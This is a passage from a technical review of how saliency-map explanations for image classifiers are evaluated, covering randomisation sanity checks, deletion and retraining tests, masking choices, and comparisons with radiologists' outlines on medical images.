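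These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which fits the finding that trained filters select which image patches remain in the map. They don't show that the method can explain why a network chose one class over another. The evidence is also mostly example maps, without similarity scores for a large set of images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the tests may be so easy to pass that they can't distinguish one method from another.

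The result also depends on the network's design, so a developer can't rely on a pass from a different network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested three networks that find and label objects in photographs. It scored how the maps changed on 15 detections, using features such as texture and artefacts. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, but on Faster R-CNN guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method becomes the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps kept SSIM high even as the pattern moved across the image.

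### Noise and the layers left intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* against ranking methods by how much their maps change. One problem is that the similarity measures favor noisy maps. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero, so a useless map would get the best possible score. Plain gradient maps are very noisy, which may explain part of their success in the test.

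Another problem is that cascading randomisation starts at the top and leaves the lower layers trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain water, no layer above them can use it, so an accurate map leaves the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to the next value.

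The skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones because much of the signal went around that layer. Since the output had barely changed, a completely different saliency map would have misrepresented the network.

Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the patches each map marked and measuring how much the prediction score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient methods on this test, although they did worse on weight randomisation.

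The objection about intact layers doesn't apply to the bone-age example, because every weight in that network was random. The objection about tasks might apply, since a trained network's map could reasonably highlight the bones too. Either way, two virtually identical maps can't help a developer find out what the trained network learned.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage for noisy maps. Their first revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does, before comparing maps. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so trained lower layers can't keep supplying the same features. The averaging made the gradient-based maps look much less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. However, the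 largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains some of the original differences but probably not most of them.

The second revision doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates their entropy, ξ, which is higher when the values spread more evenly over the bins. The score is

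(ξ after randomising the whole network − ξ before) / ξ before.

A network with random weights should produce a less orderly map, so a higher score is better. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. But the entropy of a map's values doesn't depend on where they are, so the score could stay the same if a highlight moved from one lung to the other. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random values.

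No method was consistently best under the revised tests. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues count all the methods as passing a simple yes-or-no test. They also checked the consistency of the original test and its two revisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions were usually somewhat more reliable than the original, but not by enough to separate closely ranked methods.

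Recent papers have adopted only some of these changes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the original test as a supplementary diagnostic and randomises only the last three layers of a VGG-16, so the convolutional layers stay trained. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the convolutional and linear layers and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. It still reports rank correlation, although Hedström and colleagues point out that noise can lower this measure too.

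*FedXCrop* (2026), a November paper on recognising crop diseases, shows how much the depth of randomisation can matter. It reports the average rank correlation with the original maps for 40 images of apple plants:

| Random layers, counting from the top | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Plus the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Plus the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
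| Plus four more | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Plus four more | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's map stayed nearly the same until the middle of the network was randomized, and *FedXCrop* concludes that the method partly fails. The first two rows alone would not justify that conclusion, because an accurate map can stay similar while the lower layers are intact. The 0.26 for the fully randomized network is better evidence that some of SmoothGrad's map comes from the image and the network's design. The paper rightly advises caution about SmoothGrad's higher rate of pointing to diseased spots.

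### What a pass or a fail allows a developer to conclude

A map that stays the same when every weight is randomized can't help debug the network or explain its decisions. This failure rules out the method for that network and task, but Yona and Greenfeld's results are a reason to repeat the test on other networks and tasks before rejecting the method altogether.

If only the top layers are randomised, the developer also needs to know how much the network's output changed. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 paper that includes both convolutional networks and transformers, checked this for a transformer method called LeGrad. Randomising the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps' correlation with the originals stayed above 0.93. LeGrad clearly failed this test, because its maps barely changed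 even though many predictions did. For other methods, the paper compared the correlation after randomisation with the correlation between maps of different images. This is a more realistic baseline than zero, since maps of unrelated photographs can look somewhat alike.

*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 paper on networks that read heart traces, compared how quickly the maps lost similarity to the originals with how quickly the networks lost accuracy during randomization. For all methods, both declined at the same rate over the first three randomization steps. Maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation still had some correlation with the originals when the whole network was random. The same comparison would work for an image classifier.

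Passing the tests shows that the weights influence the map. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. The cattle paper calls a pass "a weak guarantee" and does not claim that its maps locate lesions, because no vet had assessed them. A larger change under randomisation does not make one passing method better than another, because noise alone can enlarge the change.

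### Changes that should make no difference

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some maps change when a developer adds the same constant to every pixel, even though the prediction does not. Take again the linear network with S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9. Gradient times input divides its score of −1.2 into 0.6 and −1.8. Now store the same image on a scale where every value is higher by 1, and subtract 1 from the score to compensate:

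S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.

The pixels are now 1.2 and 1.9, and the score is still −1.2. The two networks give the same answer and the same gradients for every picture. But gradient times input now gives 3.6 and −3.8, so two pixels that differed threefold in importance look almost equal.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline stays at 0, which is darker than black on the new scale. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original 0.6 and −1.8. The completeness check doesn't reveal the wrong baseline either. The shift doesn't affect Grad-CAM if the network's first layer compensates for it, because all later feature maps and gradients stay the same.

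Kindermans and colleagues call this requirement input invariance, which means that a map should respond to a change in the image only as the network does. The constant shift is a simple case because the map should not change at all. In practice, a developer who switches between software packages should check how each one scales brightness before comparing the maps they produce.

### Small changes to radiographs

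For most small changes to an image, we don't know in advance exactly how the map should change, but it should change more when the prediction changes more. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They compared original and altered images, and calculated the correlation across images between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed. They call this measure prediction–saliency correlation.

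Suppose three alterations change the prediction by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If they change the map by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of changes is 1. If they change the map by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is 0, because the changes in the map have no linear relationship to the changes in the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues used 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images to test seven saliency methods, including plain gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025), a summary card for the same work, describes two kinds of altered image. Some were altered to change the prediction, to test whether the map would change too. Others were altered to change the map, to test whether it would change without a matching change in the prediction.

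On the chest radiographs, the best correlation for any method was 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) in the first test and 0.12 (0.0 to 0.25) in the second. Zhang and colleagues also tested a company's research prototype without access to its internal workings. They lowered its area under the curve, a measure of how well it separates patients with and without a finding, by 8.6 per cent while its maps remained unaffected. A clinician could not have told from those maps that the predictions had become less reliable.

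The alterations were also hard to see in the images themselves. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of chest radiographs and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8 per cent of the time.

These low correlations come from images altered for the purpose, so they don't show how often maps go wrong with ordinary differences in exposure or positioning. A map can also stay the same for a good reason. If a small alteration weakens the evidence for pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, the score may fall while the highlight correctly stays in place. Zhang and colleagues measured changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, so a map that faded evenly would probably count as unchanged. This reason fits the second test less well, where the map moved without a matching change in the prediction. People can also alter an image so that its map changes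 while the prediction stays the same.

A stable map can still be a bad one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues made small random changes to images and recorded the largest resulting change in the Integrated Gradients map. Averaged over ten images, this change was 0.29 for the trained Inception network and 0.32 when all its layers were random. The random network's maps were almost as stable as the trained network's, so a developer needs to test stability and dependence on the weights together.

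## Checking that the marked pixels matter to the prediction

A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and stay stable under small changes, yet still mark pixels that don't affect the network's prediction. The direct check is to change the marked pixels and run the network again.

### Covering one region at a time

The oldest version of this check is occlusion, in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and measured how far the probability of the class dropped at each position. On the 224 by 224 radiograph, a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions in each direction, so an occlusion map takes 169 forward passes. Someone who already has a Grad-CAM map needs fewer passes, because they can cover the highlighted region, then regions of the same size elsewhere, and compare the drops.

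Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check their own deconvolution pictures. When the square covered the structure that a picture showed, activity in the corresponding feature map fell sharply, so the pictures did show what activated the map.

Covering one region at a time misses evidence when another region is enough to support the same prediction. Suppose the collapsed edge of the lung and the drain are each enough to give "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.9. If the developer covers only one of them, the other keeps the probability at 0.9, so neither seems to matter. To find such evidence, the developer has to keep earlier regions covered while covering new ones.

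### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned cumulative removal into two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a constant colour, run the network and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the next few per cent as well, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
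4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the map marks what the network relies on, the probability collapses early and the area is small. Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels are gone. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30.

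If the developer removes the pixels in random order instead, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.55. The test needs this comparison because the area also depends on the network and the image. If the network's probabilities had all been half as large, starting at 0.45, the same map would score 0.15 without being any better.

Insertion instead starts from an image without detail and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve.

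Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on where a person would look, so that a map can score well for marking the road under a car if the network relies on the road.

They use a different replacement for each test. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels onto a plain background creates sharp edges that can fool the network. For example, an oval patch on plain grey may look like a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

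*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion, where secondary details help to rebuild the object. Reporting only one of the scores therefore partly determines which method ranks highest. The paper treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion starts far from it.

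### The trouble with blanked images

The main objection to these tests is that a half-blanked radiograph resembles nothing in the training data. The probability may drop because evidence is missing or because the image is strange, and Wang and colleagues point out that the two causes are hard to separate.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network had failed mainly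 because it had never seen such images.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The developer makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset.

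The ROAR test requires a lot of computation. To compare 18 ways of making a saliency map on three collections of photographs, Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets, half of them for a variant that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, because of the computation required.

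The standard pixel-level methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal, and no better than a simple edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the gradients without the noisy copies brought only a small gain.

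ROAR measures the accuracy of a network retrained without the marked pixels, so it only indirectly tests whether the original network relied on them. If accuracy doesn't fall, the marked pixels may have been irrelevant, or the retrained network may have learned to use other pixels that carry the same information. In the second case, the original network could still have relied on the marked pixels.

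An artificial example in the same paper shows the difference, though Hooker and colleagues use it to argue for retraining. Each data point has 16 values, only four of which contain information about the label. They removed the values in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. But all 16 values also share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative values to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model probably relied on them. If so, a faithful map of that model should mark them, but ROAR would count this as an error.

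### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more practical problem with ROAR, which favours maps whose marked pixels form solid blocks. On photographs of 200 bird species, they compared two ways of removing pixels without using a map. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy in per cent.

| Share removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
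|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50 per cent | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90 per cent | 62.0 | 5.3 |

The rectangle looks like the far better explanation, although it contains no information about any network. Removing scattered dots leaves neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing, while removing a rectangle can take out a whole head or wing.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps without using the image or the network again. This blurring can't add information about the network, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Yet the blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. Across the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in the retrained networks' accuracy.

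They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR while losing all its information about the network. Suppose each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. A method might rank the first pixel top for some networks and the second top for others, so its maps give the user some information about each network. If these maps are all replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel top, that information is lost. The new map still gets the best possible score, because removing the first pixel removes all information about the label.

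This bias casts doubt on some of the good results. In the 2018 benchmark, the two winning variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that Grad-CAM did well on ROAR and suggested that its smooth maps might be the reason. When the same paper smoothed the maps from its own method, they did about as well as Grad-CAM's. The bias does less to explain why plain gradients did worse than random pixels, since random pixels are scattered too.

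### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Retraining also lets the new network use the shape of the removed area as a clue. If the removed pixels cover exactly the area of a bird, the hole has the bird's shape, and the network can learn to identify the species from it. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", reduces this leak by filling each removed pixel from its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect. The filled image is also more like the images the original network was trained on, so a developer can skip retraining and compute only the filling and the extra forward passes.

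Blurred maps still tend to score better when the removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, and blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. On a radiograph, filling can also restore the feature that the test should remove. If the marked pixels lie inside a large pocket of air, their neighbours are air as well, so the filled patch still looks like a pneumothorax.

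Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps beside the scores, so that readers can see whether a method scored best because of the shape of its maps. They don't advise giving up either test.

### Four kinds of masking on the same breast scans

The choice of replacement can decide whether a method appears to work at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) with a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. It cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. The researchers tested it on 116 single-breast scans.

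They removed patches in four ways. Black masking replaced each patch with a value 10 standard deviations below the mean, and white masking used a value 10 standard deviations above it. Both values are outside the range of any test scan. A third method used the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking left the patch out of the network's calculations, so it needed no replacement value. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout, a method for transformers, combines the attention of all layers with the gradients for a class.

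| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 against 0.355 for a random order, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that none of the maps marked pixels that mattered to the prediction. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 against 0.512 for a random order, a clear difference. Most of that difference comes from the random order's score, which was much lower with black masking because black patches damaged the prediction wherever they fell.

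The best method also depends on the protocol. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly ahead under black masking, Grad-CAM was narrowly ahead under white and darkest-value masking, and the two tied under attention masking. Over only the first 30 per cent of the removals, which test the brightest part of the map, gradient attention rollout scored better, at 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117. These gaps are too small to establish a winner, but a paper could easily report one by picking a protocol.

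Poolpol and colleagues also compared maps made for one class with maps that ignore the class, such as some attention maps, which show where information flows regardless of the answer. To make the class-specific methods comparable, they averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for random. HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421, so it went from well behind Grad-CAM to ahead of it. A plain map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407, which is worse than the class-specific Grad-CAM map but better than the averaged one. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention maps therefore comes from being class-specific.

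Attention masking isn't available for a convolutional network, whose filters need a value at every pixel, so the darkest-value column is more useful for these networks. The darkest value stays within each scan's brightness range, and using it gave a gap of 0.153 between Grad-CAM and random order, nearly as large as the 0.176 with attention masking. These results come from one transformer that classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, so a developer should still try more than one replacement and report the random-order result for each.

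### A sharper map that was less faithful

In August 2026, Ahmed and Syfullah, in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran the deletion and insertion tests on a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.37 per cent accuracy. They made Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps on a 14 by 14 grid for 200 test images, and used a blurred image for the replacement pixels in both tests.

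| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop, per cent (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | Not reported |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order, so the highlighted regions mattered to the predictions. But Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM. Its maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the tighter maps leave some of it out. A viewer would probably have preferred the tighter maps, because the fingers distinguish one sign from another.

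Their explanation is plausible, but the scores may exaggerate the difference. If a map is zero over most of the image, it doesn't rank the pixels outside the highlight, so the later part of both curves is left to chance. The average drop favours broad maps even more directly. To compute it, a developer multiplies the image by the map, so only the highlighted parts stay visible, and records the percentage by which the probability falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 33 per cent. A companion score measures how often the probability rises instead.

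A map with full strength everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect drop of 0, although it singles out no region. Lerma and Lucas's masking test, in which Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM, may have favored Grad-CAM++ for the same reason, since its maps may have left more of the image visible. In their November 2026 evaluation, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues kept deletion and insertion but left out the average drop and its companion, because earlier work had found a flaw in those two measures.

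### What a high attribution doesn't imply

Even a map that does well on deletion may not support the conclusion a reader draws from it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for an important group of methods, the map need not help readers at all in predicting what would happen if a pixel changed somewhat.

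The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness, which Integrated Gradients users check by adding up the attributions, and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which don't divide a difference in output among the pixels.

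A single pixel with brightness 0.6 and a baseline of 0 is enough to show the idea. Completeness fixes its attribution at f(0.6) − f(0), however the function f behaves between 0 and 0.6 or just above 0.6. Each function below starts at 0 and follows one straight line to its value at 0.4, then another through its value at 0.6 and beyond.

| Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel |
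|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Output rises |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Output falls |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No change |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but each behaves differently near the image, so a positive attribution doesn't imply that a brighter pixel would raise the score. The fourth shows that a network's output can be sensitive to a pixel whose attribution is zero.

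Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of pixels under two assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the range of changes in question, as a black baseline does for a small change to a pixel that isn't nearly black. The class of possible networks must also be flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any two kinds of behaviour near the image, one network can show the first and another the second, yet both have the same attribution. No rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the attribution can therefore guarantee that its sensitivity and specificity, in the medical-testing sense, add up to more than 1, the total for a coin toss.

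This worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open whether trained networks happen to behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks for handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and tested whether the maps could be used to predict the direction of the effect, or which pixels had a large one. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is a harsh test for images, because a single pixel rarely matters much and readers look at regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

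The result is compatible with a good deletion score. In the one-pixel example, setting the pixel to the baseline value changes the output by exactly its attribution. Integrated Gradients correctly measures the effect of changing from black to the image there, but readers go wrong when they use it to predict the effect of a smaller change. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change.

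*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume functions with many bends. It proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for this approach.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the network directly. For example, a developer can check whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray by changing the watermark's pixels many times and recording the output. They calculate that for 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. They assume that the network's output changes no faster than its input, and they count a dependence as a change in output of more than 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent. The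 number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an exhaustive search over a whole X-ray is not feasible. A saliency map can still help the developer choose a few regions to test.

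## Comparing maps with the regions experts mark

Another way to check a saliency map is to compare it with a radiologist's outline of the disease. This measures localisation rather than faithfulness. The scores are easy to misread because even a map that contains no information about the patient will sometimes overlap the outline.

### Peaks, overlaps and shares

The simplest score is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the marked region, and the score is the percentage of maps that hit. The brain-tumour percentages that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported for SVD-Fusion CAM were scores of this kind. The map doesn't have to cover the whole region or stay inside it, so a map that peaks on a lung nodule gets full credit even if it also highlights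 most of the other lung.

To measure how well a saliency map overlaps the region an expert outlined, the developer picks a threshold and keeps only the part of the map above it. The usual score, intersection over union, is the area this highlight shares with the outline, divided by the total area the two cover together. If the highlight covers 300 pixels, the outline covers 100 and they share 80, the score is 80 / (300 + 100 − 80) = 0.25. A highlight six times as large as the outline can't score above 1/6, even if it covers the whole outline.

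The share of saliency inside the outline is the sum of the map's positive values there divided by their sum over the whole image. It needs no threshold, and any positive saliency outside the outline lowers it.

### What a map scores by chance

A peak placed at random hits a region with a probability equal to the region's share of the image, so an enlarged heart is much easier to hit by chance than a nodule. Many tests also enlarge the target by allowing a margin of error. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, counted any peak within 5 millimetres of a lesion as a hit. A round lesion 16 millimetres wide fills 1.3 per cent of a breast that covers 159 square centimetres of the image, but with the margin the target fills 3.3 per cent.

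The share of saliency has the same problem. Suppose a lesion fills 1.3 per cent of the breast and receives 13 per cent of the saliency. That sounds low, but the lesion has 0.13 / 0.013 = 10 times the breast's average saliency per pixel, while the rest of the breast has 0.87 / 0.987 = 0.88 times the average. The lesion therefore gets about 11 times as much saliency per pixel as the rest. Jaheen takes the base-2 logarithm of this ratio and calls it the energy lift:

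energy lift = log₂ [(share inside / lesion area) / (share outside / remaining area)]

Here it is about 3.5 bits. Each additional bit means the ratio has doubled, and a uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size. Jaheen also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform map into the lesion's share, so that a lesion with no saliency gets about −6.7 bits instead of minus infinity. The highest possible score still depends on size, at 12.9 bits for a lesion that fills 1.3 per cent of the breast and 11.9 bits for one twice as large, so a fair comparison between groups of patients must also adjust for lesion size.

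A uniform map is also too easy to beat when a disease tends to occur in the same place. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged the outlines from their training and validation radiographs and used the result as every new patient's map. They scored maps from 0 to 1 by how well the pixel values separated diseased pixels from the rest. For pneumothorax, the average outline scored 0.142. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it, and plain gradients, SmoothGrad and both versions of Integrated Gradients did worse. Only XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients values over whole segments of the image, did better, at 0.224. For pneumonia, the average outline beat every method except XRAI.

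Networks trained on the outlines scored higher than any saliency map, with 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia, where XRAI scored 0.519. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend training a network to find the disease when the user wants its location.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested position separately from size. Qiu drew a box around each map's highlight, then moved the same box to a random place, to the centre of the image, or a set distance away. A map is evidence of localisation only if its original box is more accurate than the best of the three moved boxes. The test used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn for eight findings, and a map's box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the radiologists' box was at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. With DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, CAM's boxes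 had an average accuracy of 48 per cent, but the moved boxes still scored 37 per cent. For Grad-CAM the figures were 53 and 36 per cent.

A related score divides the shared area by the area of the predicted box alone. By that score, a fixed box was enough to locate every enlarged heart, so Qiu left enlarged hearts out of the main count. Across three networks and both scores, CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings.

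A low score can still reflect real skill. Grad-CAM located only 13 per cent of nodules, but in each of three training runs it found every nodule that the moved box found and seven to ten more.

The choice of threshold can also make the same maps look better or worse. With the threshold at half of the map's range, CAM's typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent cut this to 2.1 times. Accuracy rose from 53 to 59 per cent when an overlap of 0.1 was enough, but fell from 14 to 7 per cent when Qiu required 0.5. Papers should therefore report how large the highlights are compared with the outlines.

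### Radiologists as the comparison

Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a saliency map can't realistically be expected to match theirs perfectly. In 2022 a Stanford team released CheXlocalize, a set of chest radiographs with outlines for ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the test images, and three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team then scored the three readers and seven saliency methods against the reference outlines. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which divides the change in the network's score from a baseline image among the input pixels.

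Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the methods, but averaged over the findings, its overlap was 24 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent lower. The gap varied widely and was largest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent for overlap and 66 per cent for hits. A high classification score does not guarantee an accurate map. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network's predictions had an area under the curve of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's peak landed on the device only 36 per cent of the time.

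Size and shape explain much of the pattern. In a linear fit, Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.57 higher for the largest example of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact. Overlap was also lower for irregular shapes, but the number of separate patches had no clear effect. One would expect these failures from a coarse grid, though the fit doesn't prove that the grid causes them.

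Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, consolidation and collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), but it didn't significantly beat them on hits for any finding. The overlap result may be partly because the three readers drew smaller outlines than the reference group. Qiu found that the readers' outlines typically had only 68 per cent of the area of the reference outlines, and an outline that small can't score above 0.68 on overlap even if it lies entirely inside the reference. When Qiu applied the moved-box test to these readers, they passed on between four and seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group served as the reference. CAM and Grad-CAM passed on two or three. The test is therefore hard but passable, although it was somewhat easier for the readers because Qiu scored them only on findings that both groups had marked.

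Grad-CAM also did worse than radiologists with a newer network. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on radiographs from another hospital and tested it on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of them, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists' points. Results again depended on the finding. The peak hit 96 per cent of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images, but only 5 per cent of thickened lung linings on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi.

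### Do maps work less well in dense breasts?

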